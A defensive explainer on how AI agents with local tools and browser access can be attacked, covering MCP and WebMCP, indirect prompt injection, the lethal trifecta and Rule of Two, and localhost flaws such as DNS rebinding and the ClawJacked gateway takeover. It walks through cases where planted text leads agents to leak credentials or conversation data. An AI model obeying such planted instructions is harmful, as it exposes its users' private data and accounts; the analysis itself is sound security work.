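# Security risks of AI agents acting through local tools and browser-exposed actions

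## How agents reach local programs and actions on web pages

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads its surroundings, chooses an action, receives the result and continues until the task is done. Agents edit files and run commands on their users' computers, and they click, type and buy on websites where those users have already signed in. They also read a great deal of text written by strangers, some of them hostile, and text alone can be enough to steer an agent into an action its user never asked for. The harm depends on which programs and pages the agent can reach and whose authority it acts with.

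The model produces only text, so it relies on a *host application* to open files and load pages. The host application is the program that runs the agent, passes it text and carries out its requests. It may be a browser, a desktop app or a code editor. Each request names a *tool*, a function with described inputs that the model can ask the host application to run. *Local tools* run on the user's machine and include file readers, command lines and programs that control a browser. An *agentic browser* has an agent, built in or added as an extension, that can read pages and act on them.

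### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out when the Mill Street library closes on Saturday and to add the time to an errands list. The host application offers the model two tools. One loads a web page and returns its text, and the other adds a line to a file on the user's disk.

The host application adds standing instructions from the company that made it before the user's sentence, along with each tool's name, prose description and list of inputs. The model processes all of this at once and outputs a tool call, a short structured text with the name of the page loader and the address to load. The host application recognises the format, runs the tool, appends the library's page to the existing text and runs the model again on all of it. The model then outputs a call to the file tool, with a file name and the line to add. The tool writes the line and returns a confirmation.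 On the third pass, the model outputs a plain reply to the user, and the loop stops.

| Text that enters the model | Enters on | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | First pass | The maker of the host application |
| Tool names, descriptions and inputs | First pass | The developer of each tool |
| The request | First pass | The user |
| The call to the page loader | Second pass | The model |
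| The opening-hours page | Second pass | Library staff, and anyone else whose words the page carries |
| The call to the file tool | Third pass | The model |
| The confirmation | Third pass | The file tool's developer, through its code |

The user wrote one sentence of this and has probably not read the rest. The library's opening-hours page is *untrusted content*, meaning any text or image that the agent reads but that neither the user nor the maker of the host application vouches for. The term applies even if the library is trustworthy, because nobody on the user's side has checked the page, and its event notices or visitor comments may come from people the library doesn't know. A tool description by an outside developer can also be untrusted content.

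### MCP: hosts, clients and servers

Developers once had to write a separate connector for each combination of AI application and outside service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardizes how host applications find and call tools offered by separate server programs. About a year later, one directory listed more than 18,000 MCP servers, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

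The protocol has three parts. The host is an AI application, such as Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor or ChatGPT. Servers are programs that offer tools, data and ready-made prompts. Clients are small components inside the host that each hold the connection to exactly one server, so a host connected to a file server and a calendar server runs two clients.

When a client requests a server's list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, a machine-readable statement of which inputs the tool accepts. The client passes these to the model, so the descriptions are in the same input as the user's request. A description containing malicious instructions can therefore do as much damage as a hostile web page. If the model outputs a tool call, the host routes it through the right client, the server runs the function, and the result comes back the same way.

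Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, each server receives only the context it needs, and no server should be able to see into another. These boundaries separate the programs, but the model's input can still contain descriptions and results from all the connected servers, so a result from the calendar server can influence the model's next call to the file server. Servers can also send requests to the host, for example for text from its model or an answer from the user.

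Clients and servers have two standard ways to connect, and the July 2026 revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), keeps both. In the first, stdio (standard input and output), the client starts the server as a process on the same machine, writes messages to its input and reads replies from its output. Model Context Protocol (2025), the previous revision, shows that the client also shuts the server down. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* describes the second way, in which the server is an independent process with its own web address and can handle many clients. It listens on a port, a numbered entry point where a program accepts network connections. The server may run on the user's machine or on one across the internet.

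A stdio server takes messages from the program that started it, while a server on a port can receive them from any program able to reach that port. If the server on a port runs on the user's computer, those programs include the web browser and any pages open in it, so the server has to check who sent each message. Neither arrangement limits what the server does with a message. A local server normally runs under the user's account, so the operating system lets it open any file the user could open.

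### Three ways to act on a web page

An agent can act on a web page using a text snapshot of it. The browser holds each page as a tree of elements, called the document object model (DOM), and derives from it a simpler accessibility tree for screen readers. The host application converts one of these trees to text and labels every button and field. The model then outputs the label of the element to click or fill, which identifies that element precisely. But a snapshot can contain text that the screen does not show, and it omits words that appear only in images.

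Other agents work from screenshots. The model receives an image of the page and outputs a position to click or keys to press, and the host application simulates the mouse and keyboard. This also works in any other window on the desktop. The method depends on the model interpreting the screenshot correctly, and a picture of a button looks the same in a screenshot as a real button.

Both methods leave the agent to guess what a control is for, and a layout change can make the guess wrong. *Page tools* remove the need to guess because the web page offers actions to the agent as named functions instead of buttons and forms. WebMCP is a proposed browser interface for registering such tools. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a demonstration by the proposal's backers, compares the two approaches on a booking form, where the agent either works through more than 40 page elements or calls one of three tools.

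A page registers a tool by running a line of JavaScript that supplies a name, a description, an input schema and the function to run. *Imperative API*, Google's guide for web developers, gives the example of a shop that offers a tool named `get_order_status` (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026). The agent reads in the description that the tool searches orders and returns their number, shipping status and location. The schema allows five periods, from today to the last six months. The shop's developers write the function that looks up the orders in ordinary code. A page can also turn an existing HTML form into a tool without any script by adding attributes for the tool's name and description (InfoQ, 2026).

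The browser keeps the list of registered tools, presents it to the agent and runs the matching function when the agent calls a tool. The agent may be part of the browser, an extension, or a chat assistant inside a web page. According to Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026), tools belong to the page that registers them, so each new page has to register its own. An agent has to visit a site to learn which tools it offers.

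The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, compares a page with tools to an MCP server whose tools run in the page's own script. As with an MCP server, whoever controls the page writes both the tool descriptions and the results that reach the model. Because the model still reads text chosen by the site, Google Chrome Labs' claim that page tools are more secure than reading the page is hard to accept as a general claim. Microsoft points out that WebMCP does not prevent an agent from operating the site's other controls, so the older ways of acting on a page remain available.

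### Where WebMCP stands

WebMCP is a draft from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. It is not a W3C standard and is not on the track to become one. Google opened a public origin trial with Chrome 149 (Chrome for Developers, 2026), in which a site can sign up to enable WebMCP for its visitors. Microsoft offers it as an experimental interface for testing in Edge 159 or later, according to the company's December 2026 documentation. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that it also works in ChatGPT's built-in browser.

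Other browser makers are less supportive. web-platform-dx's *document.modelContext*, a page from a project that tracks browser support for web features, lists Safari's position as opposed, with security and privacy among eight areas of concern. W3C TAG's *Incubation*, minutes from W3C's architecture reviewers, also records the Safari team as negative, although an unofficial guide, *WebMCP*, described Safari's position in November 2026 as still under discussion. The TAG minutes describe Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as interested and watching. Farolino (2026), arguing for the proposal from Google's side, went further and wrote that Mozilla supports the JavaScript route specifically.

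Farolino was answering the reviewers' main objection, that better-labelled HTML might help agents enough without a new interface. He cited developers' tests in which page tools used three to eight times fewer tokens than operating the page and ran four to five times faster. Security has been just as contentious. Minutes of the community group's August meeting, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), show that the architecture, privacy and security reviews were unfinished. At that meeting, Farolino called security one of the biggest sticking points and mentioned confusion over the same-origin policy and the mixing of data between tabs.

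### Origins, sessions and the user's authority

Browsers separate sites by *origin*, the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. `https://shop.example/cart` and `https://shop.example/orders` share an origin because only the path differs. `https://mail.example/inbox` has a different host name and so a different origin. A server on the user's machine at `http://localhost:3000` also has an origin, and a second server at `http://localhost:4000` has a different one because the port differs.

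The *same-origin policy* is the browser rule that stops scripts from one origin reading data from another. A script on the shop's page cannot read the inbox, even when both are open in the same browser and the user has signed in to both. The rule mainly restricts reading, so a script can still send many kinds of request to another origin but cannot see the reply.

After a user signs in, a site typically gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests. The site treats requests with that cookie as the user's own. If an agent clicks a button in that browser, the request carries the same cookie as if the user had clicked. A page tool can also use the signed-in state because it runs inside the page. The site still checks whether the account is allowed to read these messages or place this order, but it doesn't check whether the user or the agent decided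 to act, so it allows the agent's request if the user has permission.

An agent in a logged-in browser acts with the user's authority on every site where the user has a session. The same-origin policy offers little protection because it restricts what a page's scripts can do, and an agent that reads one tab and then types in another is not a script from either page.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

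As in the library example, a language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words turned into numbers. Host applications insert markers to show where the user's message ends and a tool's result begins, and developers train models to give the parts different weight. But that weighting is a learned tendency that nothing in the model's architecture enforces. In its guidance for people who build page tools, Chrome for Developers (2026) attributes this weakness to the single sequence and concludes that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model.

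In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in untrusted content so that the model treats them as commands. The attacker does not type anything to the agent and only has to write something it will later read. Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues gave an early account of the problem in their 2023 paper *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, and that an attacker can exploit these applications remotely by planting text where they are likely to retrieve it.

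Databases once had a similar flaw, when programs pasted users' input straight into commands. Programmers largely fixed it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* stresses that running the model on the user's own machine does not provide one. A local model reads trusted and untrusted text in the same way as one in a data centre.

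A model could not ignore every instruction it finds in a document and still do what users ask. When a user asks an agent to follow a recipe or to install a program as its manual directs, the user wants the instructions in the document carried out. Whether a sentence is a command or just information depends on what the user meant, not on the sentence alone.

### The confused deputy

An agent in this position can become a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. In 1988, Norm Hardy described the case that gave the problem its name. A compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, had permission to write in a protected system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission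 to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

Each access check in that story worked as designed. The system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, and it was, but the system had no way to check on whose behalf the compiler was writing. An agent is in the same position when it acts with access to the user's files and sessions. The compiler took only a file name from outside, and its code determined what happened to that name, but an agent reads whole pages of prose, and any sentence in them may affect which tool it calls next and with what inputs.

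## Listing what an agent can read, reach and change

As with Hardy's compiler, an agent's permissions limit what a hostile page or email can make it do, so securing an agent starts with listing them.

### Four lists

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, uses the term *reachable surface* for the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. For an agent with local tools and a browser, this means listing its inputs, tools, accounts and destinations.

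Inputs are everything that enters the model: web pages, emails, files, images, tool descriptions and tool results. The host application may add more on its own. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Victor Huang, 2025) assumes that a browser agent may receive browsing history, personal preferences and payment details. The list should also show who can put text into each input.

The inventory should record the worst thing each tool can do as well as its normal use. This is hard for general-purpose tools. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPIDES* that the same click tool may follow a link or delete an account, depending on what it clicks. The entry for such a tool should realistically cover everything the user could do by hand on any site where the browser is signed in. The inventory therefore also needs a separate list of every website, mail service and code repository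 for which the agent has a session or a stored key, and what each account may do there.

Exits are the routes by which data can leave. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls them almost limitless. Any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image, and so can a link that the agent shows the user, if the user clicks it. If the model runs on another company's servers, everything the agent reads goes there too. Page tools add an exit that looks like an ordinary search form. Huang describes a clothes shop whose tool requests not only a size and a price but also the customer's age, location and pregnancy status. An agent that knows these details and fills in every field gives them to the shop.

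OpenAI adds two estimates. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible with all enforced controls in place. The *maximum completed effect* is the worst outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is needed. OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent can't send one alone. But it has already read the sensitive records, and they may leave by another permitted route.

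Lists of what an agent can read, reach and change go out of date quickly. OpenAI warns that a connector that only reads today may gain a write action in its next update. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a survey of 177,436 tools in which the share able to change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

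### Who can put words in front of an agent

Six kinds of attacker recur in public research, and they differ in how much they control.

The owner of a web page controls everything on it, including the text, the scripts, and the names, descriptions and results of any page tools. Someone who posts on the page controls only their own review, comment or message, but it may appear on a site the user trusts. A tool that returns comments returns whatever people wrote in them, so these posts can also reach the agent through an honest site's page tools, as Chrome for Developers warns. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) extends the category to anything the page's owner can't vouch for, such as listings that a shop imports from other sellers.

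Third parties also supply parts of many pages. A frame displays a page from another origin inside the main one, often for an advertisement. The same-origin policy stops the frame's scripts from reading the page around it, but an agent that reads the whole window sees the contents of both. A third-party script that the site's owner has loaded can write directly into the main page. According to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), neither the user nor the site's operator knows in advance what this content will be, and the attacker may control only a promotional note that an honest company's script passes on. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that Google's automated attack tests prioritize social media posts and advertisements because they reach so many people.

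A browser extension has whatever permissions the user granted at installation, which may include reading pages on signed-in sites. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) examines Supersonic AI, an extension that the Chrome Web Store listed as an email assistant for Gmail and Outlook. The extension used its permissions to take sensitive data from the pages of a trusted web application. Such an extension can take data without deceiving an agent, and one that can edit pages can also change what an agent reads.

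Whoever writes a document or code project controls text that an agent will consult while it works, perhaps long after it was written. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated this risk on Google's coding tool Antigravity. A hostile integration guide on the web led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through its browser, as Willison recounts in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

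The maker of a tool server has the strongest position of the six. The maker writes the descriptions and results that the model receives, and can change them after the user has approved the tool. The maker also writes the server's code, which can do harm regardless of what the model does. Outsiders have fewer means of attack. Acharya and Gupta describe outsiders who plant text in the results of legitimate tools, or who lead an agent to chain harmless tools into a harmful sequence.

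### Trust zones and the paths between them

The security firm Trail of Bits tested several agentic browsers and in January 2026 published a model of how data moves through them. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the system into four trust zones:

- The chat context holds the conversation history, the agent's loop and its other components on the user's machine.
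- Third-party servers run the agent's remote components, mainly the model itself when another company hosts it.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user visits. Each is a separate zone with its own private data.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' websites and documents.

Every tool moves data from one zone to another. Trail of Bits sorts the unwanted movements into four classes of violation.

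| Class | Where the data goes | Tools that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat context | Page fetchers, file attachments |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | From browsing origins into the chat context, and on to the model's host | Readers of signed-in accounts or browsing history |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | From the chat context into browsing origins | Tools that log the user in or add to the history |
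| CTX_OUT ("context out") | From the chat context to the external network | Anything that makes a web request, even indirectly |

An agent that can both fetch pages and open links can leak part of its conversation, because the two tools share the chat context. If the model treats the fetched text as a command, the page's author can influence what goes into the next web request. If that request reaches a server the author can observe, the author receives part of the conversation. Both tools work as intended, and a reviewer looking at either one alone would find nothing wrong, since fetching a page only brings text in and the agent normally has no reason to put anything private in a link's address. CTX_IN makes the leak much worse, because the conversation then includes data from the user's accounts.

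Trail of Bits demonstrated several of these combinations. INJECTION alone made an agent name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. With REV_CTX_IN, a hostile page silently logged the user into the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private details. INJECTION and CTX_OUT leaked the conversation, and adding CTX_IN leaked data from other sites where the user was signed in. In another test, a direct message on Instagram led to the theft of contact names. Trail of Bits classes that case as INJECTION and CTX_OUT only, but it seems to involve CTX_IN as well, since the contact names entered the chat from Instagram. The vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so Trail of Bits did not name the products, and outsiders can't check whether the vendors have fixed the flaws.

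The classes help in choosing a fix. Running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies blocks both CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN, but the agent loses access to the accounts that made it convenient. Replacing one broad tool with a narrow tool for each service keeps some of that convenience but may require dozens of tools.

Trail of Bits designed its model for browsers, so it has no separate zone for the user's own disk. Deleting a local file doesn't fit any of the four classes. To cover an agent with local tools, the model needs the disk as a fifth zone, with paths into and out of it.

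### The lethal trifecta

Willison's *lethal trifecta* is a shorter test for data theft. If an agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out, an attacker can trick it into leaking the private data. These three properties correspond roughly to CTX_IN, INJECTION and CTX_OUT, but they apply to any agent, and private data includes local files.

Willison cites GitHub's official MCP server as a single server with all three. It could read public issues (which anyone can file), open the user's private code repositories, and publish proposed code changes. He lists more than a dozen other affected products from 2023 to 2025 and reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. A user who combines tools from different makers has no vendor to rely on for such a fix.

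Most of the danger comes from combinations of tools, according to Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) in *Parasites in the Toolchain*. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers, used a language model to sort them by description, and ran the suspicious ones in a real host application. They confirmed that 1,062 tools could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. Of these, 1,043 could do only one of the three, and two could do all three. A reviewer who checks tools one at a time would therefore pass nearly all of them. The real total is probably higher, because about 30% of the servers required outside accounts that were hard to obtain.

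Zhao and colleagues then assembled ten sets of three tools, with one tool for each property, and ran each set ten times in the code editor Cursor with automatic execution on. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 runs, and nine of the ten sets leaked at least once. The set that never leaked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a music catalogue, and the researchers suspect that these tools had too little in common for the model to chain them. The choice of model mattered even more. In a second experiment, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attack, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually failed to resist. That experiment used only three attack texts, so it is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet would resist an attacker who kept adjusting the text.

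### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers unwanted changes as well as theft. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting a file or placing an order. A new session starts with a fresh context that contains nothing an attacker wrote in the last one. If the agent needs all three properties within a session, it should not operate autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions. The name echoes Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for browser programmers about combining untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

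Meta illustrates its Agents Rule of Two with Email-Bot, an invented assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam message could make it forward the inbox to a stranger. Its developers could remove its exposure to untrusted input by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or remove its access to private data by running it in a test environment with no real mail. They could also restrict its outside communication by limiting it to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. It might start on the open web without access to private data, then switch permanently to internal systems with outside communication disabled.

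### Where both rules run into trouble

An agent with no private data can still delete files. If it reads web pages and can empty a folder, a hostile page might lead it to do so, and the lethal trifecta test doesn't cover that risk. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that his test covers only data theft and praised Meta for adding changes of state. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labeled the combination of A and C "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as files in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

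Ayzenberg's answer makes the rule consistent, but applying it now depends heavily on how people interpret B. Someone working through a checklist could easily decide that B doesn't apply to a folder of holiday photos, since it may contain no secrets, and let the agent run unsupervised. It is safer to ask two questions under B: what would do harm if an outsider read it, and what would do harm if it changed or disappeared?

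The other problem is that most useful agents need all three properties. Email-Bot does, and so does a coding agent that reads documentation online, opens a private project and runs commands. Zverev and colleagues wrote 56 legitimate browsing tasks for a security benchmark, and 22 of them required data to pass between sites. They included such tasks on purpose, so the proportion is not a good estimate of how common they are in everyday use. Still, their example of collecting laptop specifications from several shops into a note-taking app is an ordinary request.

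For agents like these, the Rule of Two mostly means requiring human approval. Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning blindly and that approval works poorly for background processes. Information-flow control is a more selective alternative. It labels data by source and permitted readers, and blocks actions that would violate the restrictions those labels set. The two rules are more useful for rejecting a design than for approving one.

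### Counting the combinations in an expense agent

Suppose an employee uses an agent to file her travel expenses. It finds receipts in her email and a local folder, then fills in her employer's web expense form. Her email connector also includes a tool for sending mail, which the task doesn't require.

| Tool | Untrusted content it reads | Private data it opens | Exit | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
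| Mail reader | Messages and attachments from anyone | Her mailbox | None | Nothing |
| Mail sender | None | None | Mail to any address | Sends messages in her name |
| Folder tool | Receipts downloaded from shops | Bank statements in the same folder | None | Renames and deletes files |
| Form filler | Colleagues' comments on claims | Her past claims and bank details | Text and files sent to the expense site | Submits claims |

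Data theft requires a source of untrusted content, a store of private data and a way to send data out. The agent has three sources, three stores and two ways to send data out, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. An unwanted change requires only a source and a tool that can change something. The agent has three such tools, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 combinations.

| Tools available | Theft combinations | Change combinations | Can it still do the job? |
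|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 18 | 9 | Yes |
| No mail sender | 9 | 6 | Yes |
| No mail sender, folder tool read-only | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| No folder tool | 8 | 4 | Only for receipts in email |
| No mail reader | 8 | 6 | Only for receipts in the folder |
| No form filler | 4 | 4 | No |

Removing the mail sender halves the number of theft combinations to nine, and the employee loses nothing. Making the folder tool read-only as well doesn't reduce the theft combinations further, but it halves the remaining change combinations, which an analysis based on the lethal trifecta would have missed.

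Some combinations are more dangerous than others. If the agent has no mail sender, a stranger who emails a fake receipt might still cause a false claim, but couldn't collect stolen data without access to the expense site. A colleague who can comment on her claims and view them could plant instructions and read the results. The count is also too low if any exit is missed. If the host application loads images from the web in the agent's replies, the full set of tools has three exits and 27 theft combinations. If the form filler is a general browser tool that can open any address, the agent could use it to send data to any site on the web.

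Every version in the table still has properties A, B and C, so the Rule of Two requires supervision for all of them, whether the theft count is 18 or 4. The count is useful for deciding where to put that supervision. If the agent has no mail sender and its folder tool is read-only, all nine theft combinations and all three change combinations go through the expense form, so the employee can check them at one point, before the agent submits a claim. This works only if the form sends nothing before then, and some web forms save a draft while the user is still typing.

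## Stopping websites from calling local tools directly

The employee with the expense agent can check each claim before the agent submits it, but this protects her only if every tool call comes from the agent. Suppose her folder tool runs as a server listening on a port on her computer. A web page open in her browser may be able to send requests directly to that server to rename or delete her receipts. Because these requests bypass the agent, neither a more careful model nor an approval step in the host application would stop them, so the server itself has to refuse them.

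### Why a loopback address is weak protection

Developers often set such a server to listen only on the *loopback address*, 127.0.0.1 or `localhost`, which a computer uses to send messages to itself. Other machines, even those on the same network, cannot connect to the server. But the browser runs on the same computer and executes scripts from every site the user visits. If one of those scripts connects to the server, the connection comes from 127.0.0.1, just as it would from the user's command line. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, describes two incompatible ideas of trust: the network treats the connection as local, while web security treats it as belonging to the site that supplied the script.

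The same-origin policy keeps the page from reading the server's reply unless the server allows it, but it doesn't stop every request. For some kinds, the browser first sends a preliminary request, called a *preflight*, and continues only if the server's response permits it. The browser sends other kinds without this check, so the server may already have deleted a file by the time the browser withholds the reply from the page.

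Browsers protect WebSocket connections less. A *WebSocket* is a connection that stays open and carries messages both ways, and the browser applies neither the reading rule nor the preflight to it. The browser does name the page's origin in the opening request, in a line called the Origin header, but the server has to decide whether to accept that origin. According to Luz, most WebSocket servers never check. If the server accepts, the page can send it messages and read the answers.

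*DNS rebinding* gets around the same-origin policy by exploiting DNS, the system that translates host names into numerical addresses. The attacker serves a page from a host name they control, then points that name to the user's machine, so the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's site and lets the page read its replies.

### Five public cases

Between June 2025 and February 2026, flaws of this kind became public in five pieces of agent software. Four are in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws, and have severity scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

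| Software | Flaw | What was missing | Severity | First version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector | CVE-2025-49596 | Authentication | 9.4, critical | 0.14.1 |
| MCP TypeScript kit | CVE-2025-66414 | Default protection against DNS rebinding | 7.6, high | 1.24.0 |
| MCP Python kit | CVE-2025-66416 | Default protection against DNS rebinding | 7.6, high | 1.23.0 |
| Playwright MCP | CVE-2025-9611 | A check on the Origin header | 7.2, high | 0.0.40 |
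| OpenClaw gateway | ClawJacked | Three checks on local connections | High | 2026.2.25 |

Developers use MCP Inspector to test and debug MCP servers. It has a client and a proxy, an intermediary program that can start MCP servers on the developer's machine. According to *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the proxy did not authenticate the client. Anyone able to get a request to the proxy could therefore run commands on that machine. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable with the discovery. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596*, Anthropic received the first report on 26 March 2025 and a second, independent report from Oligo Security on 18 April. Two separate reports within a month suggest that the flaw was not hard to find. The public entry followed on 13 June.

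The next two flaws were in software kits that developers use to build MCP servers. *CVE-2025-66416 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains that the Python kit left protection against DNS rebinding off by default. If a server ran over HTTP on localhost without authentication and its developer had not configured the protection, a malicious website could call the server's tools or read its data on the user's behalf. The severity score of 7.6 reflects these preconditions, but also the fact that the attacker needs no account and the user only has to do something as ordinary as opening a page. The TypeScript kit, which OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) identifies as the official one, had the same default, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) gives the flaw the same score.

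Fixing a kit doesn't fix servers already built with it. Each developer has to adopt the new kit and release an update, and each user has to install that update. Even the latest version of a server can therefore contain an old kit.

Microsoft's Playwright MCP server lets agents control a browser. Before version 0.0.40, it did not check the Origin header, so a web page could use DNS rebinding to call its tools, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026). The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) credits Jonathan Leitschuh with finding the flaw.

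The ClawJacked flaw is the most instructive of the five because the software already had most of the right defences. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's machine and connects to messaging apps, calendars, files and development tools. Its central program, the gateway, accepts WebSocket connections on a loopback port. It had an Origin check, a login, a pairing step for new devices and a limit on password guesses. Luz found that each of the following exemptions was harmless alone but that together they let any website the user visited take over the gateway:

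- The gateway checked the Origin header only for clients that identified themselves as its web dashboard or chat widget. OpenClaw's developers had assumed that command-line tools and native apps never connect from a browser.
- It approved new devices automatically if they connected from the loopback address.
- It did not count or slow failed password attempts from that address.

An attacker who got in had administrator access and could read conversations, change settings and send commands to the user's other connected devices, within limits set on each device. They could also message the agent as if they were the user, which is worse than indirect prompt injection because the agent is supposed to obey the user.

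Luz works for Oasis Security, which sells access controls for AI agents, and his paper ends by promoting those controls. But he reports that OpenClaw's team rated the flaw as high severity and released a fix within 24 hours. The flaw was in the core program, so it exposed even users who had installed no extensions.

### What each repair stops

The most thorough fix is not to open a port. A stdio server runs as a local process of the host application, so a web page has nothing to connect to, and the entries for both kits confirm that such servers were unaffected. The drawback is that clients can no longer share one running server. A stdio server's security also depends on the program that starts it. MCP Inspector's proxy, for example, started servers over stdio but accepted unauthenticated requests to do so.

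If a server does need a port, it should check two headers on every request. The Origin header names the site the request came from, so the server can refuse any site not on a short list. The Host header contains the name the browser used to reach the server. In DNS rebinding, that is the attacker's host name, so a server that accepts only `localhost` and `127.0.0.1` will refuse the request. These checks stop websites because scripts on a page cannot alter either header. They do not stop malicious software already on the machine, since programs outside the browser can set both headers to any value.

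The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers that use Streamable HTTP to validate the Origin header on all incoming connections, and to refuse a request with an error if the header is present and invalid. The draft published shortly before the July 2026 revision contains the same two rules. It also requires servers to support only POST requests, while the November revision required GET as well. This helps because browsers attach an Origin header to every POST request but omit it from some GET requests.

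The refusal rule doesn't cover requests without an Origin header, so non-browser clients can still connect. The check therefore can't replace authentication, which MCP's security guidance recommends for local HTTP servers, according to NVD. A product's support for MCP also doesn't show that it follows the Origin rule. According to the two CVE entries published a week after the November revision, the official kits had left the relevant protection off by default.

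A secret token provides the authentication that MCP Inspector lacked. The server generates a long random string, the user or the host application passes it to each legitimate client, and the server refuses any request without it. A web page cannot get the token, and neither can another user's program on a shared computer. Malicious software running under the user's account may still be able to read it from the client's files.

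The token has to be random. OpenClaw accepted either a token or a password chosen by the user, and in Luz's laboratory test a script in a browser tried more than 300 passwords a second. At that rate, it could try 10,000 common passwords in about half a minute. A random 128-bit token has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a script making 300 guesses a second would have almost no chance of finding it in a human lifetime.

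Rate limits protect users who choose a password anyway, but OpenClaw's limit didn't apply to loopback connections, so it didn't slow password guesses from a web page. The standard limit was ten attempts a minute, with a five-minute lockout for anyone who exceeded it. Had it applied, an attacker who stayed just within it would have needed almost 17 hours to try the same 10,000 passwords, and the user would have had to keep the page open the whole time.

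With pairing, the server holds each new device in a queue until the user approves it, so a correct password isn't enough to get in. OpenClaw approved local connections automatically, which let a hostile page skip this step. Both this exemption and the missing rate limit came from treating the loopback address as proof of trust. Local connections should face the same checks as remote ones.

### Chrome's permission for the local network

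Users often can't tell whether a local server makes these checks, so browser makers have begun to restrict the requests themselves. Since Chrome 142, released in October 2025, websites have needed the user's permission to contact the local network. MDN's *Local network access* describes three groups of addresses: public ones on the internet, local ones on the user's own network, and loopback ones on the user's own device. The browser asks for permission when a public site sends a request to a local or loopback address, or when a local site, such as a company intranet, sends one to a loopback address. Only pages with a secure connection can receive permission. Chrome silently rejects requests from other pages, according to *Intent to Ship*, the Chrome team's launch notice (Thompson, 2025).

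Chrome applies the rule to the IP address a host name resolves to, so the permission should also cover DNS rebinding. The permission replaced an earlier plan in which local devices would have opted in through preflight requests. Web developers had mixed reactions to the new design, partly because it adds a prompt.

The first version of the permission covered ordinary requests and pages loaded in frames, but not WebSockets, so it would not have stopped ClawJacked. Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 147* (2026) records that the release of 7 April 2026 extended the permission to WebSockets and to WebTransport, a newer kind of two-way connection. Luz's paper, published about six weeks earlier, describes the gap as still open. Chromestatus's *Intent to Ship* (2026) had announced the change a week before Luz published, so it was not a reaction to the paper. Chrome Platform Status' *Network / Connectivity*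 lists a further extension, in Chrome 154, to downloads that continue in the background.

Coverage of WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls and other direct connections, is less clear. MDN lists it among the affected types without naming browsers. The device-management company Jamf says that Chrome 146 covers it, but Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) list only WebSocket and WebTransport as additions.

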